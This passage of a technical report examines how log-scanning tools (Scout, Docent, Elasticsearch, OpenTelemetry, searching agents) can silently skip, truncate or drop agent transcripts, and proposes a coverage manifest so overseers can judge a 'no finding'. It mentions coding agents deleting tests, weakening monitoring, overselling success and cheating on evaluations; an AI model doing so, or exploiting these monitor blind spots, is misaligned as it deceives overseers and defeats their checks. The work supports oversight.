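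If a scanner reports only positive detections, Dubois and colleagues advise users to also review a sample of the transcripts without detections for false negatives. If a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen negatives and finds no missed deletions, the miss rate among all negatives is probably below 6%, at 95% confidence. But a sample can easily leave out a single event. If one of 194 negative transcripts contains a missed deletion, a random sample of 50 has only a 26% chance of including it. For rare behaviour, the guide suggests running the scanner on a larger dataset, or using a broader scanner first and reviewing what it flags by hand.

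To draw the sample, the reviewer has to know which transcripts the model read. UK AISI's *Scanners* notes that a scanner often returns a result only where it detects something. If a transcript has no result, the model may have read and cleared it, or may never have received it. The reviewer therefore has to start from the list of selected transcripts and remove those with errors.

Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal scanner against human labels on 400 samples and report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 for distinguishing refusals from non-refusals. Their earlier keyword search for terms such as "sorry" and "dangerous" had missed clear refusals. The high score is encouraging for the method, but they call refusal relatively objective to label, and Santano's much lower recall was on a subtler question.

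### Rebuilding a manifest from the stored results

Scout doesn't produce a coverage manifest, but an overseer could assemble much of one from the scan's specification, its results table and the scanner's code.

| Manifest entry | What Scout stores | Can the overseer rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts selected | Identifiers, filter conditions, any limit on the number | Yes |
| Transcripts removed before the scan | Nothing, if the user filtered them out while copying | Only from the original store |
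| Failed transcripts | The error and whether it was a refusal | Yes |
| Errors in earlier attempts | A list for the last attempt only | Not from that list |
| Messages loaded | The input and its identifiers | Yes |
| Messages removed before the prompt | The scanner's file, version and code commit | By reading the code |
| Segment boundaries and replies | The scan's own model calls, among its events | Probably, but no column counts segments |
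| Share of tokens read | Token totals for the agent's run and for the scan | Not from those totals |
| Message behind a statement | The message's identifier | Yes, if the model cited it |
| Exact passage behind a statement | The model's explanation | Only if the explanation quotes it |

Scout's token total for an agent's run is the number of tokens spent on the task. An agent normally sends its whole context again at every turn, so one that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 turns produces a transcript of 100,000 tokens but may use about 5 million. If an overseer estimated coverage by dividing the tokens the scan used by the run's total, a scan that read every word of that transcript would appear to have covered 2%. To get the real share, the overseer would have to count the tokens in the stored messages and compare them with the text in the scan's own model calls.

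The documentation shows what Scout can record, but not whether anyone looks at it. An overseer who gets a "no" from a colleague or a dashboard may never open the results table, let alone the scanner's code.

Organisations that run Scout can also change what it keeps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs it on a platform called Hawk. For scanners that read whole transcripts, Hawk stores a reference to the input instead of a copy, according to METR's *Running Scout Scans*, a guide current in December 2026. The overseer then needs the original log and permission to open it to rebuild what the model received.

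Hawk is stricter than Scout's defaults about which transcripts a scan covers. If Hawk cannot scan one of the transcripts on a user's list, it does not start the scan, and a run fails if it would cover fewer transcripts than the user selected. When a user scans everything they have access to, the launch message gives the number of evaluations the user excluded and names the sets left out because their import hadn't finished. For sets that involve a model the user can no longer access, it gives only the number.

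## Docent: queries that decide what the model sees

After the scan, overseers who use Scout have to reconstruct what the model received. Docent, a platform from the research lab Transluce for analysing agent runs, sets out most of this in a plan that a person can read before any model reads a transcript. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that Docent is designed this way because people now hand such analyses to coding agents, which can parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that fit a misleading story. None of these mistakes shows in the final output.

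### How a plan produces model calls

To answer a user's question, a coding agent writes a short Python script with two kinds of step. A query step runs a read-only database query that selects, filters or counts. A reading step sends query results to a language model. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, each row of the query's result becomes one model call, and the row's columns fill the blanks in the prompt. The query therefore determines how many calls Docent makes and what goes into each one.

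Docent collects the steps, works out their order from the references between them, and shows the plan on a web page. Queries run by default, while reading steps can wait for approval, so a reviewer can look through the selected rows before paying for any reading. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, the page shows a one-line summary of each reading with the source of its data, the full prompt, the required output format and, after the run, a table with one row per input.

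This review is optional. An account setting can approve readings automatically, and the sample prompts in Transluce's *Docent Agent* include an instruction to accept the plan. The overseer can still read the plan afterwards, but may already have the answer by then.

### From 100 transcripts to a list of categories

Transluce's worked example looks for common mistakes by agents. The table applies its four steps to the invented store of 230 transcripts.

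| Step | What it does | What drops out | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | Selects 100 transcripts | The other 130 | The query, its limit and the 100 identifiers |
| 2. Reading | Summarises each agent's mistakes in one or two sentences | Whatever the model omits from the summary | The prompt, the model's name and every summary |
| 3. Query | Gathers the summaries into one row | Any transcript without a stored summary | The query and the list of summaries |
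| 4. Reading | Groups the summaries into 5 to 10 categories | Details that don't fit a category | The prompt and the categories |

The first step sorts transcripts by identifier and takes the first 100. Docent assigns the identifiers at random and rejects uploads that set their own, so the 100 are close to a random sample and avoid the bias of taking the shortest or the oldest. Running the script again would not widen the coverage, because it would select the same 100. The page shows 100 rows and a limit of 100 but no total, so a reviewer can't tell whether the store holds 230 transcripts or 23,000 unless the script includes a query that counts them all.

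The second step removes most of the text. If each summary takes about 50 tokens, the summaries total 5,000 tokens and replace roughly 26 million. The model is prompted for mistakes and may not count a deleted test as one, particularly if the run then passed. Each call also covers one transcript, and a run with several agents has several transcripts in Docent, so the sample can include one agent's part of a run and leave out another's.

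The third step collects what the second one stored. If six calls had failed without leaving a result, it would gather 94 summaries and raise no error. The last call receives all of those summaries, so a count taken at that call would show full coverage. But its prompt requires 5 to 10 categories, and a deletion mentioned in only one of 100 summaries could easily end up in a category such as "poor handling of tests".

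### What a reading leaves out of a transcript

By default, a reading step gets the full content of every message but no metadata from the run, the transcript or the message. This can hide data that Transluce advises users to load. To find out why agents failed at software tasks, Transluce recommends including the tests that ran and their execution logs. To catch faulty answer keys, it recommends putting the exact answer in the metadata. A user who also stored the test logs in the metadata and kept the default setting would be asking the model about tests without showing it the logs. The reviewer can check the setting by clicking on the input in the prompt.

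A filter can also restrict a run to transcripts with certain names. Transluce's example includes only those called "main" or beginning with "solver". If a helper agent called "cleanup" deleted the test file, that filter would exclude the evidence, but the run would still appear in the results.

For longer transcripts, the query can select a slice, a continuous range of messages such as the last five. Transluce notes that if the range runs past the end of the transcript, Docent returns fewer messages and no error. This is harmless when a three-message transcript yields three messages instead of five. But a slice of messages 200 to 400 from a 150-message transcript would presumably be empty, and a model asked whether the slice contains a deletion could correctly answer "no". Another of Transluce's examples selects three messages on either side of the first error, using a position stored in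 the metadata. This query skips every transcript without that field, including any where nobody recorded the error.

Scout splits long transcripts automatically, but Docent's documentation doesn't describe a similar feature. For long or numerous transcripts, Transluce suggests sampling at random, or summarising each one and clustering the summaries. A transcript that doesn't fit the reading model's window would probably produce an error. In the invented store, a model with a 400,000-token window couldn't take most of the 14 transcripts that average 714,000 tokens. Transluce's published code keeps a list of errors with each model output. When it loads an output, it writes those errors to the program's log unless they are all context-window or length errors, the kinds most closely tied to long transcripts. If a reply is cut off at its length limit, the code logs a warning and passes on any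 partial text.

### When a query returns too few rows

The server returns at most 10,000 rows per query. If a collection held 12,000 transcripts and the first step selected them all, the reading step would make 10,000 calls and skip 2,000 transcripts, or 17%. The row limit would not affect the step that gathers the summaries, because 10,000 summaries in one list count as one row. The summaries might still overflow the context window of the model that clusters them.

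A program can detect when the cap has truncated a query's results. Transluce's *Execute DQL Queries* documents two fields in each result, one that records whether the server limit truncated it and one that gives the limit applied. Scripts usually discard both fields in the next line, because the helper function that converts a result into a convenient form returns only the rows. Transluce's own export example uses this helper and then prints the number of transcripts downloaded. On the collection of 12,000 it would print 10,000, which a user could mistake for a complete download. A separate function for selecting runs logs a warning when the server truncates its results.

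It is less clear whether a reviewer would notice truncated results. Transluce's *DQL steps* describes the query text with a table of results below it, but doesn't mention a truncation notice. A table with exactly 10,000 rows is reason to suspect truncation.

To get past the cap, users request the rows in pages. Transluce's export guide correctly sorts by identifier before paging, but the short example in its troubleshooting advice doesn't sort. Without sorting, a database may return rows in a different order for each page, so a script can read some transcripts twice and miss others while the total looks right.

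Queries can also miss rows for reasons unrelated to the cap:

- By default, a query may use a fast copy of the data that lags behind recent changes. An optional setting forces an up-to-date answer, and Transluce recommends it just after adding or deleting runs.
- A query covers one collection, which usually holds one experiment. If the company's agents worked in three collections, "no agent did this" needs three queries.
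- A condition on metadata removes any run that lacks the field. Transluce's demonstration on SWE-rebench, a software engineering benchmark, looks for cheating among 200 runs marked as resolved. A run with no such mark is left out along with the failures.

The demonstration's filter suits its purpose of finding out how much of a benchmark score is genuine, but it would miss agents that cheated and still failed.

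### How exact a citation is and how far it reaches

A Docent citation looks like T0B49, which refers to the fiftieth message of a run's first transcript, since both counts start from zero. In the data model, a citation can also include the start and end positions of a range of characters, which makes it span-level provenance. Otherwise it refers to a whole message, as Scout's references do. Transluce's published code uses the positions to highlight text that people have commented on, but its sample of a model's judgment has only a message label, so a user can't assume that the reading model will cite exact passages.

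The user also has to request citations for each text field in the output format. The four-step example sets no output format, and Transluce doesn't state whether citations are on by default.

When a reading gets only a slice of a transcript, the messages keep their original numbers. A citation to message 148 leads to message 148 of the full transcript, where the reviewer can also see the surrounding messages, including any the model never received. Transcript numbers are less stable, because Docent assigns them within a run by the transcripts' place in its groups and their creation time. If a user later adds a transcript to an early group, the numbers after it shift, and a bare label pasted into a report could then refer to a different transcript. Docent's website turns labels into links that use permanent identifiers.

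Transluce warns that a step can cite only the items passed directly into it, not the items that earlier steps cited. In the four-step example, the clustering model can cite a summary but not the message behind it. To find that message, the reviewer has to open the summary and follow its citations, if it has any. Transluce also suggests clustering again within each category, and each extra round adds another citation to follow. If any step lacks citations, the reviewer must search the transcript by hand.

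This can distort a claim even when every citation is correct. Suppose the agent moved a test file to another folder, the summary recorded this as "removed a test", and the clustering model created a category called "deleting tests". The category would accurately cite the summary, and the error would be visible only in the transcript. A plan can avoid this by also passing the original transcripts to the later step, but that brings back the cost and length that the summaries were meant to reduce. It may be worth doing for the few transcripts in an alarming category.

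The plan has another kind of provenance, which summarizing does not remove. It links each result to the query and prompt that produced it, and through them to the input rows. When the answer is "no", those rows are the closest thing to a citation.

### Testing the claim that no run shows a behaviour

Suppose an overseer runs the four-step plan on the invented store, finds no category for deleted tests and concludes that no run contains a deletion. If exactly one transcript contains a deletion, and it is equally likely to be any of the 230, the sample includes it with probability 100/230, or 0.435. If the summary mentions the deletion half the time and the categories preserve that mention 80% of the time, the plan finds the deletion with probability 0.435 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.174. The table compares this plan with others, keeping the starting chance of a deletion at 10% and assuming that every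 transcript fits the model's window. A direct question has a recall of 0.9, as before.

| Plan | Chance of finding the deletion | Chance of a deletion after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster summaries of 100 transcripts | 0.174 | 8.4% |
| Cluster summaries of all 230 | 0.400 | 6.3% |
| Ask directly about deletions in 100 | 0.391 | 6.3% |
| Ask directly about deletions in all 230 | 0.900 | 1.1% |

The clustered summaries barely change the overseer's estimate from the starting 10%. Reading the other 130 transcripts helps about as much as asking a better question, and the overseer needs to do both to get a reassuring answer. The 0.5 and 0.8 are guesses, but a summary of mistakes would have to be implausibly thorough to match a direct question.

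The better plan is no harder to run in Docent. The first query selects every transcript. A model then checks each one for deletions and must return "match" or "no match", with a cited explanation. A final query counts the answers, so no second model can lose a finding. If it also counts the transcripts with no answer, the overseer can distinguish 230 negatives from 224 negatives and six failures. The summaries remain useful for discovering behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Transluce similarly recommends model-written comparisons for proposing hypotheses but not for validating them.

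A near-zero percentage is hard to interpret without the counts behind it. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often coding agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. Severe cases made up 1.9% of 4,990 transcripts from a public dataset and 0.0% of 3,671 from Transluce's own use. One case in 3,671 would be 0.03%, which also rounds to 0.0%, so the percentage alone doesn't establish that there were none. Even if there were none and the judge missed nothing, the true rate for similar transcripts could be as high as 0.08%, at 95% confidence. For the study's other behaviour, overselling success, the figure for Transluce's own use is based on 3,627 transcripts instead of 3,671. Coverage can differ between two questions about the same logs, so each answer needs its own manifest.

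The judge can also miss cases, which needs a separate caveat. When NIST, the US standards agency, reported cases of agents cheating on evaluations, people had checked each case where the cheating succeeded. The agency still warned of possible false negatives and described its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

### What the plan can supply and what needs a record

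Most fields of a manifest need both the intended coverage, which is set out in a plan before the run, and the actual coverage, which can only be recorded during or after the run.

| Manifest field | From the plan | From the record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The collection and the question | The number of transcripts in the store at that time |
| Skipped by a filter or sample | The condition or limit, which gives the reason | The identifiers left out |
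| Skipped by the row cap | Nothing, unless the script pages its queries | The truncation field and the limit applied |
| Skipped after a failed call | Nothing | The error for each input |
| Truncated | The slice's range and the context settings | The number of messages sent and the number available |
| Unparseable | Fields the user chose to omit when loading the logs | Conversion errors |
| Passage behind a statement | Whether the step requests citations | The citations |

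An overseer needs both the plan and the record to list the failed calls, which are the calls in the plan that are missing from the record. An overseer who knows only that the model read 100 transcripts can't tell whether someone chose that number or another 130 calls failed. If six of 230 planned calls failed, the overseer couldn't learn that from the plan alone.

Docent can supply both entries in the "Unparseable" row before any analysis begins. When a coding agent loads logs into Docent, it first writes a document that maps each field to Docent's format and lists the fields it will omit. As with readings, the user can review this document or let it pass automatically. The converters for two other log formats, Harbor and NeMo Gym, raise an error on unsupported content. Harbor's does so for images and references to sub-agents instead of dropping them and continuing.

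A plan also makes it harder to choose a scope after seeing the results, but only if someone keeps the earlier versions. Transluce describes the normal workflow as adding steps to a script and rerunning it, with stored results reused for unchanged steps. An analyst or coding agent could try five filters and present only the one that found nothing. The script can also process results in ordinary Python between steps. If it drops some results there, the next query may list the selected identifiers without the reason for selecting them. A reviewer would have to read the script to find that reason, because the web page displays the steps but not the code between them.

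Transluce doesn't specify whether a query with stored results counts as unchanged when its text is the same but the collection has grown. A manifest should therefore give the time each query ran as well as its text.

Users could build much of the missing record with Docent's own queries. One of Transluce's examples, a "transcript coverage audit", lists the groups marked as essential that have no transcripts. The same method could list the transcripts in a collection that have no reading result. Transluce's database reference doesn't cover the tables that hold reading results, so whoever writes the audit would have to look up their columns first. The reference does cover the results of an older judging feature, which include the identifier of each run.

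## Partial results in search engines and tracing standards

Operators of large computer systems had to handle incomplete answers long before people used language models to query agent logs. Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies often use for software logs, includes a short summary of what it searched with every result. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, requires a count of some of the data that a recorder discards. A coverage manifest could copy fields from both, but both can also lose data without recording the loss.

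### The counts that Elasticsearch returns

Elasticsearch keeps documents in an index and splits the index into pieces called shards, which may sit on different machines. It searches the shards separately and merges the results. Elastic's *Search API* documentation for version 8.18 defines the fields in this table.

| Field | Meaning in Elasticsearch | Closest entry in a coverage manifest |
|---|---|---|
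| Total | Shards that the search needs to query, including any that no machine currently holds | Scope |
| Successful | Shards that ran the search | Read, though perhaps not to the end |
| Skipped | Shards that a quick check ruled out because no document in them could match | Skipped, with the reason "cannot match" |
| Failed | Shards that did not manage to run the search | Skipped, after a failed call |
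| Timed out | A flag: time ran out, so the results may be partial or empty | Truncated, without a list of the units affected |
| Relation | Whether the number of hits is exact or a lower bound | Whether a count is a lower bound |

"Skipped" is the field most likely to mislead, because it means something different in Elasticsearch than in a coverage manifest. In a manifest, a skipped transcript is one the model never received, and it may well contain the answer. Elasticsearch skips a shard only when the shard can't contain a match, as when a search for June entries reaches a shard that holds only March entries. According to Elastic's *Run a search*, the check for such shards runs by default when a search covers more than 128 shards, includes a read-only index or sorts mainly by an indexed field.

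The check is reliable only if the information behind it is accurate. A user in the 2024 forum thread *Elasticsearch 7.17.1* searched for a document by its identifier and type. The response listed 91 shards, all successful and 90 of them skipped, with an exact total of zero hits. When the user removed the condition on type, Elasticsearch skipped no shards and found the document. No reply in the thread explains this, so the fault may lie in the software or in the user's set-up. Nothing in the first response looked wrong, because Elasticsearch counts skipped shards as successful.

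A log-query tool could rule out transcripts in a similar way, for example those of agents without permission to change files. This saves money and loses nothing if the log records permissions correctly, but Wang and colleagues found that logging systems record them inconsistently. A manifest should therefore list the excluded transcripts separately and name the test that excluded them, so that the overseer can have a few of them read anyway.

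Elastic also uses "skipped" for searches that cover several clusters, which are separate groups of machines. A cluster is skipped if the search failed there and the operator had set failures on that cluster to be tolerated. Skipped clusters might matter, unlike skipped shards, and one response can contain both. A manifest that counted skipped units without giving reasons would be ambiguous in the same way.

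### Searches that stop early

Elasticsearch has no search time limit unless someone sets one. Elastic's *The _search API* explains that, with a limit set, each shard collects hits until its time is up, and the search uses the hits collected by then. A shard that runs out of time still replies, so the counts in the response can be misleading. In *Elasticsearch inaccurate shard state when timed_out is true*, a forum thread with logs from 2021, a user posted a response with the time-out flag set, 40 of 40 shards successful and a total of 2,229,157 hits marked as exact. The user knew the total was wrong because a search that finished in time found more hits and agreed with a separate database. Another participant recalled that a time-out counts as neither a failure nor a skip. Later versions may behave differently.

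A log-query tool that recorded only whether each model call returned a reply would make the same mistake. In the invented example, all 14 transcripts with over-long outputs got replies, although the tool read 3 million of their 10 million tokens.

Elasticsearch returns partial results by default. A user can turn this off for one search, or an operator for the whole cluster, so that a time-out or failure produces an error with no results. A reply in the same thread explains that an online shop wants to show customers some products even if part of the search fails, but someone adding up financial figures would rather have nothing, because the missing part could be any size.

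An overseer who asks whether any agent deleted a test file is closer to the accountant, but a "yes" remains valid even if later calls fail. The tool could therefore return a "yes" from a partial reading and withhold an unqualified "no" until it had read every unit in scope or had good reason to rule out any it hadn't read.

Counts also need a label showing whether they are exact. By default, Elasticsearch counts matching documents exactly up to 10,000 and then marks the total as a lower bound. This label prevents the error in Docent's export example, where a capped download could be mistaken for a complete one. Users who only want to know whether anything matches can have each shard stop at its first match, and Elasticsearch flags that the search stopped early on purpose. A log scan that stops at its first detection, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, needs a similar flag, or its low coverage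 would be mistaken for a fault.

The number of matches also differs from the number of documents returned, which is ten by default. If a search matches 42 log entries and a model reads the ten returned, the manifest should record ten as read.

### Losses that the counts leave out

The response includes reasons for failures but may not identify every failed shard, because Elastic lists an error only once if it occurs several times in the same index. A sample response in the guide has four failed shards but only two entries in the list. An overseer couldn't tell from those entries which agents' logs were missing. In the invented store, six failures with the same cause could likewise appear as one named transcript.

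A user who checks only that no shards failed can also miss shards that no machine currently holds, because these are neither successful nor failed under the version 8.18 definitions. The sample response in the newer guide, however, seems to count such a shard as failed. Comparing the number of successful shards with the total reveals the missing shards under both conventions.

The total can also omit relevant indexes. Users often select indexes by a name pattern, and by default a pattern that matches no index returns an empty result instead of an error. Another setting, off by default, makes Elasticsearch silently ignore missing or closed indexes that the user named. When a search finds nothing, Elastic advises users to check that the index contains data, since the data may have gone into an index with another name. If one team's agents wrote to "agents-eu" and the overseer searched "agent-*",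 the search would miss that team's logs even if every count were perfect.

Elasticsearch can also highlight the matching words in a document, a simple kind of span-level provenance. Users can limit how far into the text the highlighter looks. It highlights nothing past that limit and returns no error, so a very long log entry could appear among the hits with no highlighted passage.

### What OpenTelemetry discards

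OpenTelemetry affects an earlier stage, when the agent's software writes its log. A trace consists of records that each describe one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry calls these records spans, but in "span-level provenance" the word refers to passages of text. Each record has attributes, which are labelled values such as a tool's name or output, and can include a list of timestamped events.

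OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts* and OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* set out the limits and what the recording software must do when it reaches them.

| Loss | Default | Mark that the specification provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts a long text value | No limit | None in the trace; optional message in the recorder's own log |
| Empties a value nested too deeply | 64 levels | None in the trace; optional message in the recorder's own log |
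| Discards an attribute | 128 per record | A count of discarded attributes |
| Discards an event | 128 per record | A count of discarded events |
| Leaves out traces by sampling | Keeps every trace that starts in this software | With the newer sampler, the sampling threshold on the traces it keeps |
| Drops records when the queue is full | 2,048 waiting records | None in the trace |

A value can therefore be shortened without leaving any mark in the trace. If an operator sets a limit of 4,000 characters, a tool output of 90,000 characters looks just like one that was 4,000 characters long. A log-query tool could then read every character in the store and report full coverage despite the missing text. The overseer's best clue might be that many outputs have exactly the same length. An emptied value is even more confusing because the tool could appear to have returned nothing.

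The optional message is weak protection because it appears at most once per record, however many values the recorder cut, and some software has not provided it. OpenTelemetry's *sdk/trace* is a request to add the message to the version for the Go programming language.

OpenTelemetry specifies the limit in characters, but the Go log recorder counted bytes until *Fix sdk/log record attr value limit* (MrAlias, 2024) corrected it. A limit of 3,000 would have kept 3,000 letters of plain English but only about 1,000 Chinese characters, which usually take three bytes each.

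Google's tracing service does better by adding one number. Alongside the text it keeps, it stores the number of bytes it removed, with zero meaning that it removed nothing. Google Cloud's *Stackdriver Trace V2 Client* gives the example of a 500-byte text with a 128-byte limit. The service keeps the first 128 bytes, and the count would be 372. An overseer couldn't recover the missing text but would know that about three-quarters of the original was gone.

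Services that receive the data can cut it again. New Relic, a monitoring company, prunes, truncates or otherwise modifies attributes that exceed its limits. According to a November 2024 copy of Snowflake's *Logging and tracing limitations*, when a log or trace entry is over 1 MB, the stored record keeps only its time, its type and a description of its source, with no indication that the entry was too large. The largest tool outputs, which are the most likely to list hundreds of file operations, would lose all their text this way.

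The counts of discarded items are much more useful. Suppose a developer records an agent's whole run as one operation and adds an event for each of its 400 tool calls. With the default limit, the recorder can keep the first 128 events and discard the other 272. The record of a deletion at call 300 would be lost, but the overseer could tell from the count of 272 that the end of the run was missing.

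These limits don't matter if the trace records the time, cost and model name of every call but leaves out the agent's messages, as can happen. Before relying on a log, an overseer should open a few records and check that they contain the text of the messages.

### Sampling and full queues

Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry's sampler normally runs before an operation starts, so the omissions are unrelated to any later misconduct by the agent, unless an operator has written rules that favour some operations. In one of OpenTelemetry's examples, the rules drop all health checks, keep all checkouts and keep 10% of everything else.

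Uniform sampling works well for estimating how common something is. The newer sampler attaches its threshold to each trace it keeps, so an analyst can work out the sampling rate and scale up a count. But sampling will probably miss a single rare event. If the log keeps 10% of runs and the tool reads all of that log with a recall of 0.9, its chance of finding one deletion is 9%. By the formula for a missed event, a "no" lowers a 10% starting risk only to 9.2%, even though the tool read the whole log.

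A full queue drops records less evenly. The standard batching software queues up to 2,048 finished records for sending and drops any that arrive while the queue is full. This would tend to happen when many agents are busy at once or the receiving server is slow. If a dropped record had smaller operations inside it, their records still contain its identifier, so a tool that checks for missing identifiers could detect the gap, but this check would miss a dropped record with nothing inside it, such as a single file deletion.

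### A filled-in manifest for the 230 transcripts

The example manifest below is for the invented store, and its dates, names and settings are also invented. Each row includes a failure that its field could expose.

| Field | Entry | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did any agent delete a test file? | Someone reuses the "no" for another question, such as whether any agent disabled a test |
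| Scope | Every transcript in the store at 09:00 on 1 December: 230 transcripts, 60 million tokens before conversion | The tool searched one folder, or agents ran again after the search |
| Recording | No sampling; no limit on text length; 0 discarded events | The recorder threw the deletion away |
| Read whole | 180 transcripts, 40 million tokens | The tool opened transcripts without finishing them |
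| Truncated | 14 transcripts, 3 of 10 million tokens read; cap of 20,000 tokens per tool output | The deletion was in the cut part of a test report |
| Skipped by the filter | 30 transcripts, 6 million tokens; completed runs only | An agent deleted a test and then crashed |
| Skipped after a failed call | 6 transcripts, 4 million tokens; 4 time-outs, 2 refusals | The tool counted missing replies as "no" |
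| Skipped as unable to match | 0 transcripts | Wrong metadata ruled out a relevant run |
| Unparseable | 0 transcripts | The converter couldn't handle a new log format |
| Tokens read | 43 of 60 million (72%) | The unread transcripts were the long ones |
| Model | Model M, version of 3 November, for every call | A change of model lowered recall |
| Tool | Version 2.3; "yes" if any segment gives "yes" | Two negative segments outvoted a correct finding |
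| Recall | Not measured for this question | The model received the deletion and overlooked it |
| Unit list | Attached file with 230 rows | The totals hide which agents' transcripts went unread |

The answer above the table could read: "The tool found no deleted test file in the text it read. It read 180 of 230 transcripts in full and part of 14 others, or 72% of all tokens. It did not read 30 unfinished runs or 6 transcripts whose model calls failed." The coverage belongs in the answer because people copy answers into messages and reports without the table. The first sentence is limited to the text the tool read because a partial read can't establish that no agent deleted a test.

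Every transcript appears in exactly one state, so the rows must add up to 230 transcripts and 60 million tokens. If the tool lost a transcript without recording it, the sum would fall short. Elasticsearch's shard counts don't allow such a simple check, because Elasticsearch also counts skipped shards as successful.

The sum can't show whether text was missing before the inventory, so the manifest has a row for recording. The number of discarded events can come from the traces, but the entry "no limit on text length" has to come from the settings of the recorder and of any service that received the data. If nobody has checked those settings, the entry should be "unknown", because a blank or a zero would falsely reassure readers.

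The two refused calls may need a different model, while the four that timed out may only need another attempt. A retry should produce a new manifest and leave the old one in place, so that readers can still see what the first "no" was based on. If the retry used a newer version of the model, the unit list should also record the model version used for each transcript, because recall measured on one version may not hold for the other.

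Software should fill in these fields from its own records. An answering model has access only to the input it receives, so it cannot count the 30 transcripts that the filter removed.

### What the manifest costs

The suggested answer is about 50 words and takes about 12 seconds to read. The table takes a minute or two. At 40 tokens a row, the unit list would be about 9,200 tokens, or 0.02% of the text the tool read. Most overseers would open it only to look something up.

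Finer detail quickly makes the manifest longer. If a turn averages 1,000 tokens, the store has 60,000 turns, and a row for each would add 2.4 million tokens. It is more practical to give each transcript one row and list smaller pieces only where something is missing. The manifest would then list the position of each cut in the 14 truncated transcripts, with no further detail for the 180 that the tool read whole.

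The inventory also takes work, since the tool has to measure transcripts it will never send to a model. Counting tokens needs no model call and takes little compute, but models divide text into tokens differently. Switching models could change the total from 60 million to 66 million even if the text in the store stayed the same. Also recording a character count would let an overseer compare manifests across models.

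Upkeep is probably the larger burden. Whenever a developer adds a filter, a length limit or a converter, someone has to add its reason to the manifest. If they forget, the tool may record a transcript as read whole when the new step has removed half of it, and the transcript counts will still add up. Developers can test for this before each release by running the tool on a small store that contains an unfinished run, a very large tool output, a damaged file and a transcript whose model call always fails, and checking that all four appear in the right rows. A test with a deliberate time-out could have caught the response that marked 40 of 40 shards as successful and a wrong total as exact.

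## Agents that search the log themselves

A log-query system can also let the answering model choose what to read. The software gives the model a folder of logs and commands for listing, searching and opening files. The model works as an agent, running commands until it judges that it has enough evidence. The software cannot state the coverage in advance, because the agent decides what to read one command at a time.

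An agent can read very small pieces of a file. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) evaluates agents that classify items from software projects, and in its example run the agent takes only the lines it needs from each file. When it searches for the title of a proposed code change, it keeps only the first match, because the record has only one title. This saves money when the file's layout is known, but it is riskier when the overseer is looking for behaviour that could take many forms.

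An agent's guesses also affect what it searches for. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which more than half of web search agents' queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found. That share rose to 70–80% as a search went on. An agent that assumes people delete files with `rm` might likewise keep trying variations on `rm` and never look for a script that deletes files another way.

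### Why the share of tokens read can mislead

Suppose an agent searches all 230 transcripts in the invented store for deletion commands and gets 200 matching lines. It reads about 3,000 tokens around each one, finds no deleted test file and returns "no". That is 600,000 of the 60 million tokens, or 1%. At that coverage, the "no" would be almost worthless according to the formula for a missed event.

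But the search program compared every line in the store with the pattern. The chance that a deletion reached the model therefore depends on the share of possible deletions that the pattern would match and the share of the matches that the agent read. The table keeps recall at 0.9 and the starting chance of a deletion at 10%.

| Pattern and reading | Chance of finding the deletion | Chance of a deletion after a "no" |
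|---|---|---|
| Pattern matches 80% of deletions; agent reads all 200 matches | 0.72 | 3.0% |
| Pattern matches 30% of deletions; agent reads all 200 matches | 0.27 | 7.5% |
| Pattern matches 80% of deletions; agent reads the first 10 matches | 0.036 | 9.7% |

In the first row, the agent read about a seventieth as much text as the tool that read 72% of the store, but its "no" is slightly more reliable than that tool's (3.8%). In the last row, the agent's answer is nearly useless. A manifest for a searching agent therefore needs to include the patterns, the number of matches and how many of them the agent read, as well as the token count. An overseer who sees the patterns may notice that none of them would match `git rm` or Python's `os.remove`. The 80% is a guess, but developers could estimate it for a real pattern by planting deletions of different kinds.

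### Maps of the lines an agent read

Security researchers have built tools that recover this kind of coverage after a run. Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* describes one for Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. Both save a session file on the user's computer with the prompts, summaries of the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran. The tool uses this file to list the ranges of lines the agent read, and labels each range with the subtask the agent was reading it for. A web page highlights these lines in green and gives an overview of the whole project. For any line, the user can see how often the agent read it and for which subtask.

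Asymmetric Research tried the tool on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The agents had to look for a flaw that would let an attacker run code before logging in. Each setting got five runs with the same prompt. The words after the model names in the table are the reasoning effort settings.

| Setting | Median lines covered per run | Files touched per run | Different files over five runs |
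|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 8,300 | About 24 | Between 40 and 62 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 13,500 | About 35 | Between 40 and 62 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 17,700 | About 40 | Between 40 and 62 |
| Opus 4.6, medium | 30,300 | Not given | 395 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 31,800 | Not given | 298 |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 covered roughly twice as many lines, but its runs stayed in the obvious places for such a flaw: the code that handles packets, key exchange and authentication. Opus 4.6 spent much more of its effort on neighbouring components. Its runs at medium reasoning effort also varied a great deal, and one covered about 50,000 lines.

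Repeated runs overlapped heavily. At the extra-high setting, five runs visited about 40 files each, but at most 62 different files in total, so the average file turned up in more than three of the five runs. With this much overlap, an overseer who repeats a query to be safe may gain little coverage. Five runs that each read an independent random 30% of a log would together reach about 83% of it, but five runs that read the same 30% would reach only 30%. A manifest for several runs should therefore combine their line ranges and count each line once.

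Asymmetric Research cautions that more coverage doesn't mean better work, since careful reasoning about a small, complex piece of code may be worth more than a quick pass over everything. The comparison doesn't report how many flaws were found, so it can't show whether the broader search was better. Asymmetric Research also cautions that agents behave probabilistically and can find new bugs on repeat runs, so a run that finds nothing is weak evidence that no bugs exist. The same should hold for a search through logs.

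The method should carry over from source code to transcripts, although lines may be a poor unit there. Many logs put a whole record on one line, so a single line can hold a test report of 90,000 characters. Characters or tokens would be safer units.

### How the maps go wrong

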